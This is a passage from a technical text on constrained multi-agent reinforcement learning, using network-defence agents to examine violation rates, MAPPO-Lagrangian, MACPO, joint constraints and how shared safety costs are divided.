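An exponential is never zero, so every action that a mask does not exclude keeps a positive probability. Training can make a forbidden action very unlikely, although the entropy bonus works against this. The five CAGE agents make 2,500 decisions in an episode of 500 steps. If each decision has a 0.01% chance of violating a rule, the chance of at least one violation in an episode is

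$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5 \times 500} \approx 22\%.$$

To reduce this to 1%, the chance per decision would have to fall to about four in a million. An engineer can avoid random slips by making the agent always take its most probable action, but in some situations that action may itself break the rule. A mask can block a forbidden action completely. For the two-server rule, however, a mask on A's actions would need to account for what B is doing.

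Without exploration noise, MADDPG's policy is deterministic, so it has no such chance of a random violation at each decision. With discrete actions, the engineer must also replace the random Gumbel draw with the highest-scoring action. The policy's violations are systematic, so if it wrongly restores a server after a particular pattern of alerts, it does so every time the pattern occurs. An engineer who finds the fault can reproduce it more easily, but an intruder who finds it can also reproduce it.

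Both algorithms leave a policy's behaviour uncertain in unfamiliar states, because training adjusts the network only on situations that the team encounters. Suppose A receives two signals when B's server is offline, one from B and one from a network monitor, and the signals always agree during training. During an alert, A's score is 4 minus a weight for each signal it receives, and A restores its server if the score is positive. The weights for the two signals might be 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 0 and 6. In training, all three versions score −2 when B's server is offline, so A waits and the reward does not favour any version over the others. If an intruder then blocks B's signal, the scores become 4, 1 and −2, so the first two versions restore A's server and take the service down, while the third still waits.

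Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason why their MADDPG teams often collided despite being trained with a collision penalty. The agents and obstacles could be arranged in so many ways that training could not prepare the network for all of them.

### Why clean tests are not a guarantee

An engineer might accept all these uncertainties in training and rely on testing the finished policy. If the true violation rate is $p$ per episode, $n$ independent episodes are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

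$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 600 clean episodes, the true violation rate could therefore still be 0.5%. A single violation among them would raise the bound to about 0.8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the engineer would need about three billion clean episodes, or 95 years at one episode per second. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves a related limitation for measured costs. Even if every measurement is identical, the true average may exceed the limit, so a valid bound must include a margin.

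The bound also holds only if the engineer chose the policy before running the test. Training produces many versions of a policy, and an engineer might test them all and keep one that had no violations. Suppose 20 versions each have a true violation rate of 0.5% per episode. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 600 episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the tests are independent. An engineer who selects a version this way needs to test it again on new episodes.

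GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply the same kind of bound to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. They count an episode as a failure if the policy exceeds its safety budget or does not complete its task, because a policy that ends every episode immediately could otherwise pass as safe. They also repeat the tests with varying noise in the observations and actions, and report the range of conditions in which the policy passes. This gives the buyer much more information than a single test, but each bound still applies only under the tested conditions.

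In network defence, a violation might occur in only 0.5% of test episodes because it requires an unusual sequence of alerts. An intruder who learns the sequence and can trigger it could cause the violation in every episode.

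## Adding cost limits to training: MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess how much a team could gain by breaking the rule. In constrained training, the designer sets a limit on cost, and the algorithm determines how heavily to weigh cost against reward. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such methods for teams. MAPPO-Lagrangian applies an adjustable penalty weight to cost, while MACPO searches for updates that should keep cost within its limit.

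### The constrained Markov game

Both methods start from a constrained Markov game, which adds cost functions and cost limits to the team's shared reward. In Gu and colleagues' version, agent $i$ has one or more cost functions $C^i_j$, each with a limit $c^i_j$. The aim is to find the joint policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

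A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. The limits apply to expected cost, so single runs may exceed them. Discounting also gives less weight to violations late in a run.

Each cost depends on the state and one agent's action. The two-server rule fits this form if every step that begins with both servers offline has a cost of 1. The designer could assign that cost to both defenders, although neither controls it alone, and dividing a shared cost among agents is a separate problem. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, the model also gives every policy the full state, but in the practical algorithms each actor receives only its own observation.

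### MAPPO-Lagrangian: a price on cost

With a single cost $J_C$ and a limit $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and the task is to find the policy with the highest value when $\lambda$ takes its least favourable value. Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, not the weighting factor in generalised advantage estimation. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its value as low as one likes. If it stays within the limit, the least favourable choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the plain return. The best policy by this standard is therefore the best feasible policy.

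Training approximates this by alternating between the policy and the price. For the policy, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta J - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_C \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,(\hat{A} - \lambda \hat{A}^C)\big].$$

The cost advantage $\hat{A}^C$ measures how much more an action cost than expected. The algorithm calculates it the same way as the reward advantage $\hat{A}$, but from the recorded costs and a separate critic that predicts future cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian then puts the combined advantage, $\hat{A} - \lambda\hat{A}^C$, into MAPPO's clipped objective. Because the critics are separate, neither has to relearn its predictions just because $\lambda$ has changed.

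The price follows the measured cost. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the standard update as

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ a step size. Take a limit of 50, a step size of 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at 0. The first batch of runs costs 80 on average and the second 40. The last column follows an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 8.

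| | Multiplier | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 2 − 0 × 8 = 2.0, so its probability rises |
| After a batch costing 80 | 0 + 0.01 × (80 − 50) = 0.3 | 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, so its probability falls |
| After a batch costing 40 | 0.3 + 0.01 × (40 − 50) = 0.2 | 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4, so its probability rises |

The multiplier accumulates past excesses, so it reacts late. It is still 0.2 after the cost has fallen below the limit, and would need two more batches with a cost of 40 to return to zero. Gu and colleagues warn in their review of safe reinforcement learning that Lagrangian methods can be unstable for this kind of reason.

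In the earlier choice between waiting, a small repair and a large repair, a penalty of 500 per outage makes waiting and the large repair equally good, and both better than the small repair. The multiplier may hover around 500 while the policy swings between waiting and the large repair, which carries twice the permitted risk. The average over training can then meet the 1% limit even if the version an engineer installs does not. A policy that chose at random between waiting and the large repair would meet the limit and gain 5 points, more than the small repair's 4, but training would have to settle on that mixture.

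Small changes to how the multiplier is updated can have large effects. Zheng and colleagues compared two update methods when training a Lagrangian variant of MAPPO on a navigation task. With a fixed step size, 90.4% of test episodes contained no violation, but the team reached its goal in only 12.6%. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes, only 12.0% of episodes contained no violation, but the team reached its goal in 61.3%.

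Gu and colleagues' version differs from the worked example. Their agents update one at a time in random order, each with its own multipliers, which the pseudocode resets to zero at the start of every agent's turn. The agent then makes five passes over the batch. With a multiplier step size of 0.001 and a factor of $1-\gamma$ in the update, an excess of 30 raises the multiplier by only about 0.0015 over the five passes, ignoring a term for changes in the policy during the update. With that multiplier, a cost advantage of 8 lowers the reward advantage by only 0.012. Their settings also include a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which may be a starting value. If so, it influences the policy far more than the updates do, and anyone who reimplements the method needs to check it.

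The same idea would suit MADDPG. Each agent would need a second critic for cost, and its actor would ascend the gradient of $Q_i - \lambda Q^C_i$. The replay buffer contains actions from old policies, so the algorithm would have to measure the current policy's cost on new episodes before adjusting $\lambda$.

### MACPO: small steps, one agent at a time

Suppose defenders A and B both usually wait, and each would gain by restoring more often if the other kept waiting. If both update at once, they will restore at the same time more often and take the service down. MACPO updates them one after the other, so B's reward estimate takes A's new policy into account.

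This works because the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into a sum of individual contributions:

$$A(s, a^1, \dots, a^n) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A^h(s, a^1, \dots, a^{h-1}, a^h).$$

For example, the expected return may be −50 under the current policies, −44 if A restores, and −40 if A restores and B waits. A contributes 6 and B, given A's choice, contributes 4, for a joint advantage of 10. The order of the agents affects how much credit each one gets but not the total.

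One round of MACPO has these steps:

1. The team collects runs, and the critics estimate reward and cost advantages.
2. The algorithm draws a random order for the agents.
3. For the next agent in the order, it looks for the parameter change $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

4. It shortens the step until the batch data show an improvement in the objective and costs within their limits.
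5. If no feasible step exists, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward.
6. It reweights the batch to reflect the agent's new policy and moves on to the next agent.

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the estimated reward and cost, and $e$ is the current cost minus its limit. The cost condition assumes that cost changes linearly with the parameters, which is accurate only for small changes. The last condition defines the trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. It limits an approximation of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Raising the probability of restoring from 0.40 to 0.44 gives a divergence of 0.0033, within the limit of 0.0065 that Gu and colleagues used in their walking-robot tasks. Raising it to 0.60 gives 0.081, far outside that limit.

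A simplified actor with two parameters shows how the cost limit and the trust region interact. Raising either parameter raises the estimated return by the same amount, but raising the first also raises the cost by that amount. The trust region allows a step of length 0.1. If the cost is 0.05 below its limit, the best step raises the first parameter by 0.05, which brings the cost to its limit, and the second by 0.087. If the cost is 0.2 above its limit, no permitted step can bring it down to the limit. The recovery step lowers the first parameter by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The cost is then still 0.1 too high, so the team keeps exceeding its limit until a later update.

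### The theorem and its assumptions

Gu and colleagues state a theorem about an idealised version of this procedure. For every round $k$, every agent $i$ and every cost $j$,

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) \quad \text{and} \quad J^i_j(\pi_k) \le c^i_j.$$

Reward never falls, and expected cost stays within its limits throughout training. This would be a stronger result than one that covers only the finished policy. It assumes that:

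- the initial joint policy already meets every limit;
- the algorithm knows the exact reward and cost advantages for every state and action;
- each agent finds the best policy in its permitted set exactly;
- the trust region limits the change in every state, not just the average change;
- every policy depends on the full state, and the agents choose their actions independently given that state;
- each cost function depends only on the state and its own agent's action.

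The pseudocode allows an unsafe initial policy, but the proof does not cover that case. The guarantee that reward never falls also allows it to stay the same. How much each agent can change its policy depends on how far its teammates' costs are below their limits. If agent B's cost is exactly at its limit and agent A updates first, A may be unable to change its policy.

The proof rests on a bound on how much agent $i$'s cost can rise when the team changes its policies from $\pi$ to $\bar{\pi}$:

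$$J^i_j(\bar{\pi}) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_j(\bar{\pi}^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar{\pi}^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max |A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L^i_j$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own new policy on its cost, and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest divergence in any state.

This bound appears to be wrong in general. Suppose the designer assigns A a cost whenever B's server is offline, and nothing A does affects B's server. All of A's cost advantages are then zero, so $L$ and $\nu$ are zero too, and the bound implies that A's cost cannot rise. But it does rise if B restores more often. The error comes from applying an inequality for joint policies to a cost advantage that averages over the teammates' old behaviour. A sound version would have to count the effect of every agent's update on every cost.

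The same omission affects the practical algorithm. Suppose both defenders are constrained by a shared outage cost, which is currently 40 and has a limit of 50. If A's update adds an estimated 8 and B's adds another 8, each update passes its own check, but together they raise the cost to about 56. A later round may correct this, but only after the team has run a policy that exceeds the limit.

### What the practical algorithm approximates

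Even where the bound holds, it is also too cautious for practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If the cost is 10 below its limit, the total permitted divergence is about 0.00025, enough to move one agent's probability of restoring from 0.40 to about 0.41. At the practical setting of 0.0065, the bound on the cost increase from a single agent's update is 257. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no protection at that setting.

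Practical MACPO therefore departs from the theorem. It estimates advantages with neural critics and a finite batch, replaces the reward and cost objectives with linear approximations, and limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest. An average limit allows large changes in rare states. For example, suppose both servers have alerts at the same time in one step out of 1,000. A limit of 0.0065 on the average would allow the policy in that situation to switch from waiting 99% of the time to restoring more than 99% of the time, provided it stays the same elsewhere.

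In their review, Gu and colleagues raise a similar objection to the single-agent method that MACPO extends: no analysis shows how far the simplified problem is from the original one. They also note that recovery steps can require extra samples. MAPPO-Lagrangian has the practical advantage of needing only ordinary gradients. MACPO needs $H$, which would have over a billion entries for the illustrative CAGE actor with 33,394 parameters, although MACPO uses an iterative method to find the update direction.

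### Experiments with simulated robots

Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, with different agents controlling different parts of each robot. They compared the two methods with MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO whose agents have separate policies and update in turn. They trained each method with five random seeds. The table shows the main tasks. Each walking or running task had three versions, which divided the robot among different numbers of agents or in different ways.

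| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in a corridor with angled walls | Coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppling over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant, in a straight corridor | The same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Coming within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 |
| Two arms fitting a peg into a hole | The peg entering a forbidden area | 30 |

Both constrained methods often started with unsafe policies but quickly learned to meet their limits. Costs fell to zero on the walking and running tasks and almost to zero on the peg task, while MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO largely violated the constraints. MACPO reduced costs more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which sometimes exceeded its limits early in training. Gu and colleagues attribute these early violations to MAPPO-Lagrangian's fixed five passes.

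MAPPO-Lagrangian generally achieved higher reward than MACPO. It also outperformed ordinary MAPPO on the Ant tasks, so adding a cost limit does not always reduce reward compared with MAPPO. Neither method exceeded the reward of HAPPO, the best unconstrained method, on any task.

The baselines maximised reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would have worked as well. Gu and colleagues describe MACPO's constraints as "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as "soft", but these terms refer to how strictly each update treats the limit. Both methods limit expected cost, so even the strictest limit, 0.2 on the Ant tasks, would allow a violation in up to one run in five if discounting is ignored.

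In a later test, Zheng and colleagues counted whole episodes. In one task, three agents push a package past an obstacle. In another, four agents cross a corridor while staying close enough to communicate. In a third, six agents control traffic into a central area with a limit on the number of vehicles. The table gives averages over six training runs.

| Task | Measure | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
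|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle | Episodes without a violation | 10.4% | 9.1% | 33.4% |
| | Goal reached | 75.7% | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| | Both | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Connected navigation | Episodes without a violation | 0.9% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| | Goal reached | 51.2% | 11.9% | 53.0% |
| | Both | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% |
| Traffic | Trips completed, relative to MAPPO | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
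| | Time above the vehicle limit, relative to MAPPO | 100% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian had far fewer violations than MAPPO, but it still broke the rule in two-thirds of the package episodes. In the traffic task, both constrained methods almost eliminated violations but completed fewer than half as many trips as MAPPO. Zheng and colleagues used these methods as baselines for their own, and MACPO's complete failure on the package task may partly reflect its settings. The comparison with MAPPO is also not fully controlled, because in the first two tasks MAPPO's agents shared an actor and the constrained methods' agents did not.

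*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) finds that disturbed observations can raise the safety costs of such policies.

### An average is not a limit on every run

Suppose 90% of a team's runs have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 400. The average is 40, so the team meets a limit of 50 even though one run in ten has a cost eight times the limit. A second team with a cost of 40 on every run has the same average. In the worked example, the multiplier falls from 0.3 to 0.2 for either team, so MAPPO-Lagrangian reduces the penalty on cost in both cases.

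Small batches make the measured cost noisy. Gu and colleagues used batches of 16,000 steps, or 16 runs of 1,000 steps each. For the first team, 19% of such batches contain no costly run, so their measured cost is zero. Another 21% contain at least three costly runs, so their measured cost is 75 or more. The multiplier would respond to these differences even if the policy stayed the same.

Later researchers say that neither method guarantees constraint satisfaction in every run. Gu and colleagues write in their review that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints, and they describe MACPO's constraint satisfaction as theoretical. Zheng and colleagues accept MACPO's theory under its assumptions, but conclude that practical updates cannot guarantee it for every run because of sampling errors, approximations and finite searches. They add that MAPPO-Lagrangian lacks even the theoretical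 guarantee, because clipping and a few gradient steps do not enforce the limit exactly.

Stronger theory exists for Lagrangian training, but for much simpler problems. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two competing players with finite sets of states and actions and a limit on their combined use of a resource. The players do not know how the environment behaves, but the analysis assumes that each player's state changes independently of the other's and that some joint policy meets the limit with room to spare. Over $T$ episodes, the total excess over the limit grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. However, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it in this total. The paper also counts the 2021 work by Gu and colleagues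 among studies that lack theoretical guarantees.

### Limits on the worst runs and the worst step

A designer can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. For the team with a cost of 400 in 10% of its runs, the worst tenth averages 400, so its policy doesn't meet a limit of 50. If a policy meets this limit, at most 10% of its runs can have a cost above 50. But a policy with a cost of 400 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest also meets the limit, because its worst tenth averages 40. In their review, Gu and colleagues describe single-agent methods from 2018 that train with CVaR or chance constraints and provably converge, but they caution that these methods may not guarantee safety during training.

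The designer can also change how costs add up over a run. Zheng and colleagues give a step a cost only if its violation is worse than any earlier one in the same run, and the cost is the increase over the previous worst. If the violations at three steps measure 1, 3 and 2, the costs are 1, 2 and 0, which sum to 3, the worst violation in the run. They do not discount these costs, so a late violation counts in full. Their cost critics also receive the worst violation so far, because the same state can lead to different future costs depending on how bad the earlier violations were.

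For a rule that a team either keeps or breaks, such as the two-server rule, the first outage in a run has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0. A run's total cost is 1 if it contains any outage and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability that a run breaks the rule. A Lagrangian method that limits this expected cost therefore tries to satisfy a chance constraint on the whole run. After the first outage, however, the team has no further incentive to prevent another in the same run.

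The effect of this change varied by task. In tests that divided the cost equally among the agents and used a fixed multiplier step size, counting only new worst violations instead of every violation raised the share of episodes without a violation from 57.7% to 74.4% in the package task, but lowered it from 90.4% to 2.6% in the navigation task. The full SafeDiSTL method, which also divides the cost according to each agent's influence, reached 82.0% on the package task with one obstacle, but only 17.4% with three. Zheng and colleagues prove that the costs counted in each run add up to its worst violation, but not that training finds a policy within the limit.

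An expected-cost limit of zero, which in theory amounts to a hard constraint, works poorly with Lagrangian training. The multiplier would rise after every batch with a violation and never fall, because a batch's cost cannot be negative. Even if every violation came from unlucky exploration early in training, the multiplier would stay high afterwards, and the team could learn to do very little. Zheng and colleagues' update divides the excess cost by the limit, so the limit cannot be zero.

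## Constraints that depend on several agents at once

A cost limit on outages does not specify which defender should wait when both servers raise alerts. Restoring either server is harmless as long as the other stays up, but restoring both at once breaks the rule, so an engineer cannot find the fault by checking one action at a time.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses an abstract version of this case. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. For the defenders, this means nobody ever restores a server. But if B commits to choosing 0, A can safely choose either action.

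Separate lists of permitted actions for each agent cannot represent the three safe pairs. If "Restore" is on both lists, both defenders can restore at once, which is the forbidden pair. At least one defender must therefore refrain from restoring at every step, and the two need a way to decide which one.

### Why independent random choices fail

Suppose both servers are up. Given what each defender has observed, A restores with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. Decentralised actors draw their actions independently, so

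$$\Pr(\text{only A}) = p(1-q), \qquad \Pr(\text{only B}) = (1-p)q, \qquad \Pr(\text{both}) = pq.$$

If the first probability is positive, $p$ must be positive, and if the second is positive, $q$ must be too. The probability that both restore, $pq$, is then also positive. A team that sometimes restores only A's server and sometimes only B's after the same observations will therefore sometimes restore both.

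If each defender restores 10% of the time, each restores alone in 9% of cases and both restore in 1%. The result applies to any MAPPO team that samples its actions, because softmax gives every unmasked action a positive probability.

Agents that act separately can violate a joint constraint when they choose their actions randomly, but they do not have to choose randomly. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) give the example of a team in which exactly two of five agents must act. They calculate that independent agents succeed at most 34.56% of the time, and conclude that independent policies cannot enforce such a constraint. But their figure assumes all five agents act with the same probability. If agents 1 and 2 always act and the others never do, the team succeeds every time.

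*More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves more generally that for any joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on each other, there is a policy with independent choices that has the same expected return from every state. Similarly, in a finite problem with hard constraints, if every agent sees the full state and some policy is safe, then at least one optimal safe policy is deterministic, and each agent can carry out its own part of it. A shared actor again needs inputs that distinguish the agents.

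### Turns, shared random numbers and messages

The simplest way to avoid the forbidden pair is for the agents to take fixed turns. If a restoration takes a server offline for nine steps, A could start only at steps 0, 18, 36 and so on, and B only at steps 9, 27, 45 and so on. But if A's server raises an alert at step 1, A has to wait 17 steps, even if B has nothing to restore. The agents' clocks must also be synchronized. If B's clock is one step ahead, B starts at step 8, while A's server is still offline.

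A schedule can work even when the agents observe nothing useful. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example with two "blind" agents on a grid, whose observations never change. No rule based on the current observation alone can keep them from colliding, but an agreed sequence of moves takes both to their targets safely.

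Shared randomness lets the team vary its choices without a fixed order. Both defenders could hold the same list of random numbers from 1 to 100. A restores if the next number is between 1 and 10, and B restores if it is between 11 and 20. Each then restores 10% of the time, and they never restore together, as long as a restoration lasts only one step. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, call such a source a correlation device and point out that the numbers can be fixed before the agents start, so the agents need not communicate.

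However, the numbers carry no information about alerts. If only A's server has an intruder, half the permissions still go to B. The defenders must also stay at the same place in the list. An intruder who steals a copy of it can predict when each server might go offline.

Memory can replace shared randomness. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two agents must both choose the correct one of two actions without observing which it is. Without memory, their average reward per step is $-R/2$ if they choose randomly and independently, and zero if they share a coin flip. If each agent has enough memory to alternate between the two actions, the team receives $R$ at every step. Bernstein and colleagues prove that enough extra memory can always match the value of a correlation device from a given starting state, but leave open how much is needed.

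Shared randomness can still matter when the limit is on expected cost. Suppose a patch works only if two defenders install it at once. Installing it together gains 10 points but takes the service down, and the limit allows an outage in 10% of cases. Installing it on one server alone loses 8 points. With a shared random number, the defenders can install the patch together 10% of the time and gain 1 point on average. If each instead installs it independently with a probability of 32%, they still install it together 10% of the time, but only one installs it 43% of the time, and the team loses about 2.5 points on average. When they choose independently, their best choice is never to install it.

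The Lagrange multiplier method does not reliably find this choice. With any multiplier below 10 per outage, the best policy installs the patch every time and causes ten times the permitted outages. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves that the method can fail this way in a broader class of games, returning a policy that is suboptimal and violates the constraints.

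Communication is the most flexible option, because A can ask whether B's server is up and B can agree to keep it up until A has finished. If both ask at once, they need a rule for who goes first. They also need a working channel and enough time for a reply. To keep the service safe, each defender must treat a missing reply as a refusal, so an intruder who cuts the link can stop both from restoring anything.

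Gupta and colleagues' method combines information about all the agents' observations and available actions before each decision. It succeeded on coordination tasks 80–95% of the time, compared with 10–25% for other methods. However, it requires an exchange of information at every step and still doesn't guarantee that a constraint will be satisfied.

### What a defender cannot observe

Even a defender that never acts at random may lack the information it needs. Suppose that A's observations are the same whether B's server is up or down, and that both cases are always possible. If A ever restores after some history of observations, the same history could also occur with B's server down. A's policy would then receive the same input and restore with the same probability, and whenever it did, the service would go down. A can therefore be certain of obeying the rule only by never restoring.

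The argument does not establish how often the outage happens. If B's server is down 2% of the time regardless of what A observes, each restoration by A has a 2% chance of causing an outage. This might satisfy a loose chance constraint, but not a hard constraint.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves that if a fact must be true whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that fact whenever it takes the action. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that looks the same to the agent. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even customers who have enough.

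What an agent knows also depends on the rules the team follows. Under the fixed turns above, A knows at step 18 that B is not restoring, although A cannot observe this. If an intruder can crash B's server, A can no longer know this from the schedule. A message from B would help, but the intruder could still crash the server just after B sent it, so no policy under which A ever restores can guarantee that the rule holds.

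Yang and Yoshida's experiments show how much a team's performance can drop when its agents observe less. Two agents moved at random on a small grid with nine obstacles, and a shield, a component outside the policy, removed any move that might cause a collision. Collisions occurred in 72.7% of runs without the shield and in none with it, at any observation radius. Both agents reached their targets in 92.9% of runs when they could observe two cells around them, 90.6% with one cell and 29.5% with none. When they could observe no surrounding cells, the shield could not certify any move as safe in 32.5% of runs.

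### Why a central critic does not supply the missing information

During training, a MAPPO or MADDPG critic can observe both servers, so it can learn that restoring A's server is disastrous when B's is down. But A's actor has to choose without this information. Suppose A sees an alert, and B's server is up in 98% of such cases. Restoring has an advantage of 5 if B's server is up and −100 if it is down. MAPPO's update averages over these cases:

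$$0.98 \times 5 - 0.02 \times 100 = 2.9.$$

Training therefore makes restoring more likely after this alert, even when B's server is down. If the penalty for an outage were three times as large, the average would be −1.1, and training would make restoring less likely in both cases. A perfect critic can improve this compromise, but the actor still cannot respond differently to two situations that look the same to it.

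*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also concludes, from the equivalence of central and separate critics, that a central critic does not steer agents towards joint behaviour that only a central controller could achieve. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that central critics can make the gradient noisier, and that critics given only the state can bias it. It recommends giving the critic the agent's history as well as the state. This makes training more reliable, but each agent still acts on its own history.

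### Dividing the cost of a violation

A shared cost causes the same problem as a shared reward. If A and B restore together in a team of five, the resulting cost of 1 also discourages the other three defenders from waiting, even though their waiting was harmless.

In Gu and colleagues' methods, the designer must divide this cost among the agents. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), it is hard to design local costs that provably match a team's overall safety.

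The effects of individual actions need not add up to the total cost. If A had waited, there would have been no outage, so A's action accounts for the whole cost of 1. The same is true of B's action, so the two effects add up to 2. A method for dividing the cost has to scale these effects so that they add up to the actual cost.

SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues' method, does this for rules written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions on how quantities change over time. A rule might require a package to always stay a certain distance from obstacles. The logic gives each run a robustness score $\rho$, which for this rule is the smallest margin at any step. If the margins are 10, 3, −2 and 5 cm, the robustness is −2 cm and the violation is 2 cm.

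The method then calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would alter this score. For agent $i$ at step $t$, the sensitivity, weight and assigned cost are

$$z_{i,t} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial(-\tilde{\rho})}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\rVert_2, \qquad w_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad \tilde{c}_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\Delta c_t$ is how much the violation exceeds the worst earlier one in the run. The smoothed score $\tilde{\rho}$ replaces the exact minimum, whose derivative can depend on a single moment. The calculation follows each action's effects through the rest of the run while holding the other recorded actions fixed.

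Suppose the violation grows by 2 cm and three robots have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their assigned costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 cm, which average to the shared cost of 2 cm. If all the sensitivities are zero, the method divides the shared cost equally. A Lagrangian version of MAPPO uses each agent's assigned cost in place of the shared cost, but still updates the multiplier using the shared cost.

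The division can be wrong even when it preserves the total. The sensitivity measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot pulling the package away from an obstacle can receive as much cost as one pushing it closer. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the resulting gradient is a biased estimate of the shared cost's gradient, so training may favour a somewhat different policy than it would with the exact gradient.

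### Differentiable dynamics

SafeDiSTL needs a simulator in which the next state is a differentiable function of the actions. The derivatives can be hard to obtain when objects touch or collide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing an action slightly and running the simulation again, which takes more computation.

A defender can only wait or restore, with no actions in between, but an engineer could adapt the idea by replacing each defender's action with "wait" in turn and repeating the step. If A and B restored together, the outage would disappear in two of the five repetitions. A and B would each receive a cost of 2.5 and the others none, for an average of 1 per defender. Zheng and colleagues tested only continuous actions, so this version may not train well.

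Timing also affects how the cost is divided. If B had started a long restoration five steps before A, changing B's latest action would make no difference, and A would receive the entire cost. This would help A learn to wait when B's server is down, if A can observe this. Otherwise, A could learn only to restore less often.

### Experiments with shared constraints

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on the package, navigation and traffic tasks on which MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO had mixed results. In the package task, three robots must push a package 50 times as heavy as each of them past one, two or three obstacles. In navigation, each link needed to keep the team connected must be at most 3.325 m long. In the traffic task, the central area must hold at most about 8,786 vehicles.

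The table includes a version that counts violations as SafeDiSTL does but divides the cost equally. The figures are averages over six training runs.

| Task and measure | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal division | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle: goal reached without a violation | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Package, two obstacles: same measure | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
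| Package, three obstacles: same measure | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: same measure | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 2.6% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: trips completed, relative to MAPPO | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| Traffic: time above the limit, relative to MAPPO | 100% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

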